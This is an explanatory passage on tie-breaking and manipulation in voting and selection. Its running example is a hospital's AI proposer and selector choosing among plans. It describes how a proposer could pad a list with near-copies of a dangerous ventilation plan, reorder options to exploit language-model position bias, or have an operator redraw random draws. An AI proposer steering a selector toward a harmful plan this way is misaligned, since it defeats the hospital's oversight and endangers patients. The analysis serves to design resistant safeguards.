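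A fixed tie-breaking order helps stabilize the result when people can revise their votes, as in an online poll. *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting* (Meir, Polukarov and colleagues, 2016) studies voters who each have one vote and change it, one at a time, whenever this improves the result for them. With a fixed order for ties, the voters always stop changing their votes eventually if they switch only to a candidate who then wins. With random tie-breaking, they may repeat the same cycle of changes forever, although from any starting point some series of changes leads to a stable result.

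### What changes when ties are random

A random draw doesn't stop the fourth manager from lying. An honest report gives an even chance of lights or heating, but the lie guarantees lights. Keeping the order secret doesn't help either, because the lie works whatever the order is. Secrecy even gives the manager a reason to lie when the order favours lights.

Breaking ties at random changes how voters compare results. Suppose a voter who prefers a to b and b to c can turn a win for b into a tie between a and c by lying. If the three are worth 10, 4 and 0 to this voter, the tie is worth 5 on average, so the voter gains by lying, but would not if b were worth 6. Obraztsova and colleagues prove that the best lie is still easy to compute for every rule that gives candidates points for their places on each ballot.

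Obraztsova and Elkind's *On the Complexity of Voting Manipulation under Randomized Tie-Breaking* shows that finding a beneficial manipulation is computationally hard for several voting rules, including STV and maximin. The proof for maximin shows how a random draw can give a voter a reason to enlarge the tie. In it, a voter dislikes one candidate, who will be among the winners however the voter votes, and likes all the others equally. If r others join the tie, the voter avoids the disliked candidate with probability r/(r + 1), and so wants as many to join as possible. Each candidate joins only if the voter ranks it above certain rivals. These requirements can form cycles, which no single ranking can satisfy, so it is hard to find the largest group that can join together.

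Another random tie-break is to draw one ballot and choose the tied candidate it ranks highest. In *Ties Matter*, Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2013) compare this with drawing a tied candidate at random, using an election where half the voters rank a above b above c and the other half rank them in reverse. All three tie under Borda. Drawing a candidate gives each a one-third chance of winning, while drawing a ballot gives a and c a one-half chance each and b none.

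Drawing a ballot to break ties helps against manipulation. Tideman argued that near-copies of an option don't affect the draw, because a voter who likes the option will rank its copies next to it, and the copies then share that voter's one ballot. Lying also becomes riskier, because the draw may pick the false ballot. Aziz and colleagues prove that this tie-break makes finding the best lie under Borda NP-hard. But a compromise such as b, which nobody ranks first, can't win the tie.

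Freeman and colleagues propose a third method, which gives each ballot a very slightly different random weight and recounts the votes. If the weights come from a normal distribution, adding near-copies of an option only splits that option's chance of winning among them, but this isn't true of some other distributions. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, had already found that a voting rule can need the right tie-breaker to be fully immune to near-copies.

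### The Duggan–Schwartz theorem

The hospital might avoid manipulation by having the voting rule return a set and leaving the tie-breaker unspecified. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a rule always returns one winner and there are at least three options, each of which can win, voters can gain by lying unless the rule is a dictatorship. The theorem doesn't apply directly to rules that return sets, because a ranking of single options doesn't settle which of two sets a voter prefers.

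John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz extended the result to sets in 1992. The best-known version, by Alan Taylor, considers two kinds of voter. An optimist judges a set by its best member and a pessimist by its worst. The theorem assumes that:

- there are at least three options, and voters may rank them in any order without ties;
- the rule always returns at least one option;
- every option can be the only one returned, for some combination of rankings;
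- neither an optimist nor a pessimist can ever gain by lying.

Any such rule has a voter whose first choice is always in the set. Taylor calls this voter a weak dictator, and *Condorcet's Principle and the Preference Reversal Paradox* (2017) uses the term "nominator".

In the original version of the Duggan-Schwartz theorem, voters assign probabilities to the members of a set, with some probability on their best and worst members, and maximize expected utility. Ianovski (2016), in *Two statements of the Duggan-Schwartz theorem*, proves that the two versions are equivalent. Part of the proof shows that whenever an optimist can gain by lying, some voter who maximizes expected utility can gain too. Suppose a lie brings a better option into the set and the voter gives it a 1 percent chance. The voter's ranking allows everything in the honest set to be worth at most 2 and the new option to be worth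 300, in which case the lie is worth at least 3.

Returning every manager's first choice is a simple rule that meets all the conditions. No optimist can gain by lying, because the set already contains that manager's favourite. A pessimist can't gain either, because a false first choice doesn't remove anything the other managers named. But the set will include the ventilation plan if any manager puts it first. A hospital that wants to keep dangerous plans out may value the power to overrule a single manager more than honest rankings.

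The theorem assumes that every option can be returned alone, so it doesn't apply to a proposer that always returns exactly five plans. *Manipulability of consular election rules* (2016) studies such fixed-size rules. The theorem also doesn't apply to the hospital's original agent, because that agent tests plans against a target and asks nobody for a ranking.

Weaker standards of honesty are somewhat easier to meet. *Manipulation of positional social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori, 2025) assumes that voters know only which set an honest vote would produce. A voter prefers one set to another only if every option in the first is at least as good as every option in the second, and lies only if lying can help and can't hurt. Under these assumptions, the results for Borda and two other rules differ considerably and depend on the numbers of voters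 and options.

Uncertainty about the voting rule can also protect against manipulation. According to *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method* (2019), if six voters rank three candidates and don't know which of certain pairs of rules will apply, no optimist or pessimist has a lie that is sure to help them under both. But the paper also gives a case with four candidates and three voters in which one lie helps the voter under all four possible rules. Secrecy protects against lies that work under some rules and backfire under others, so it would not deter the fourth manager's lie, which never backfires.

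### Small bonuses

Suppliers can influence the choice without voting. If the hospital's agent is indifferent between several contractors' offers, any contractor can decide the result by lowering its price by a cent.

A preferential gap makes this kind of manipulation harder. Under maximality, even a large discount on the heating plan would leave the lights in the set, because the lights would still be safer.

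But a small increase in one score can also bring an option into the set. Maximality excluded the hot water plan because heating was equally safe, at 0.98, and saved more. If the hot water supplier can raise its safety score to 0.9801, no other plan matches or beats it on both safety and savings, so it becomes permissible. The hospital could ignore differences below 0.01, but then suppliers would compete to get just past that limit.

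### Plans that rely on favourable ties

Economists study a similar problem in leader–follower games, also called Stackelberg games. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it and chooses its own best response. If several responses are equally good for the follower, the leader's result depends on how the follower breaks the tie. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes the follower picks the tied response that is best for the leader, and a weak one assumes the follower picks the one that is worst for the leader.

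Suppose a careful method costs a contractor $100 more but is worth $1,000 to the hospital, so the hospital offers the contractor a bonus for using it.

| Bonus | Contractor's gain from the careful method | Hospital's gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $99 | −$1 | $0 |
| $100 | $0 | $900 or $0 |
| $101 | $1 | $899 |

In the strong equilibrium, the hospital pays a $100 bonus and the contractor, though indifferent, uses the careful method. Under the weak assumption, $100 doesn't get the contractor to use the careful method, but any larger bonus does. Any bonus above $100 could be slightly smaller and still work, so there is no best bonus and no weak equilibrium exists.

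The usual defence of the strong assumption is that the leader can turn a tie into a preference by offering slightly more. But a plan that relies on an exact tie is fragile. If the careful method actually costs $100.50, a $100 bonus gains the hospital nothing instead of $900. A $110 bonus costs little more and covers errors of almost $10. Leaders can't always add a margin, for example if the hospital's rules cap bonuses at $100. "On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games" (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2019) shows that a defender with a limited number of guards to assign may be unable to steer an attacker by any small adjustment.

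A designer makes a strong assumption by calling a permissible set safe because the selector will surely take one of the good options. Guarantees for the worst compliant policy require only that the selector choose from the set, so they hold even if somebody has manipulated the tie-breaker.

### The order of the list

A proposer that can't change which options are in the set may still decide their order. Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant's "A Model of Choice from Lists" (2006) analyses a chooser who sees options in sequence and may choose differently when the same options are reordered.

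Rubinstein and Salant's main condition is that if we cut a list in two, let the chooser pick from each part, and then offer the two picks in their original order, the result should be the same as for the whole list. They prove that a chooser who meets this condition acts as if they had a ranking of the options that allows ties. The chooser takes either the first or the last option from the highest-ranked group on the list, and which of the two they take may differ between groups. For example, someone might accept the first satisfactory option, or settle for the last option if none is satisfactory. This person acts as if all satisfactory options were tied, and ranked above the rest, which are also tied.

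The order of the plans affects such a chooser's pick only among plans it rates equally. If it treats all hundred plans as satisfactory and takes the first, it will pick the ventilation plan when the proposer lists that one first. But it will never pick a plan that misses the target while a satisfactory one is available.

Language models can break this limit. Peiyi Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT to judge pairs of answers in "Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators" (2023). They could make a weaker model, Vicuna-13B, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions by choosing the order of the answers. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents buy and sell for customers and businesses. All the models it tested strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. Newer models have replaced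 these, so a hospital would have to measure the bias of the model it uses.

It can do this by showing the model the same list in several orders. Shuffling the list before each choice also removes the proposer's control over the order. If a model always takes the first option, shuffling gives every option an equal chance of being chosen. This protects against reordering, but it makes padding the list with near-copies effective again, since each copy gets a chance to come first.

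### Which tie-breakers resist which manipulations?

The table compares four ways to choose among the hospital's hundred plans.

| Tie-breaker | Near-copies of a harmful plan | Small bonuses or new labels from outsiders | Steering by whoever runs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed public order | No effect if new plans go last | Work if outsiders can affect the order | Easy to detect |
| Secret order | Raise the chance of harm | Outsiders have to guess | Hard to detect |
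| Equal random draw | Raise the chance of harm | No effect unless they change the set | Possible by drawing again |
| Lowest harm score | Give the score more chances to be wrong | Work if they change the score | Possible through the score |

A fixed order resists padding well if the hospital numbers its plans before the proposer sees them. Its weakness is that everyone can predict the result. If the ventilation plan happens to come first, the hospital gets it every time.

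If the tie-breaking order is secret, outsiders can't predict which option it will select, but the people who know it can. Outsiders also can't tell whether the hospital used the order it had chosen or made one up afterwards. The hospital can let them check by depositing a sealed copy of the order before the proposals arrive.

No outsider can predict the result of a random draw, but the operator may repeat the draw until a favoured plan comes up. If a plan has a 1 percent chance in each draw, ten draws raise the chance that it comes up at least once to almost 10 percent. A public source of random numbers and a rule that allows only one draw would prevent this.

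Picking the lowest harm score is the only one of the four tie-breakers that uses information about harm, and it resists padding if the score treats all versions of the ventilation plan alike. But if the harm model has an independent 10 percent chance of missing the danger in each version, it will almost certainly miss the danger in at least one of 100 versions, and that version may well get the lowest score.

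None of the four tie-breakers protects against a proposer that leaves plans out, because a tie-breaker can choose only from the plans it receives. If the proposer returns only versions of the ventilation plan, even the fairest draw or the best harm score will select one of them. To prevent that, the hospital needs a second source of plans or a selector that is allowed to reject the whole list.
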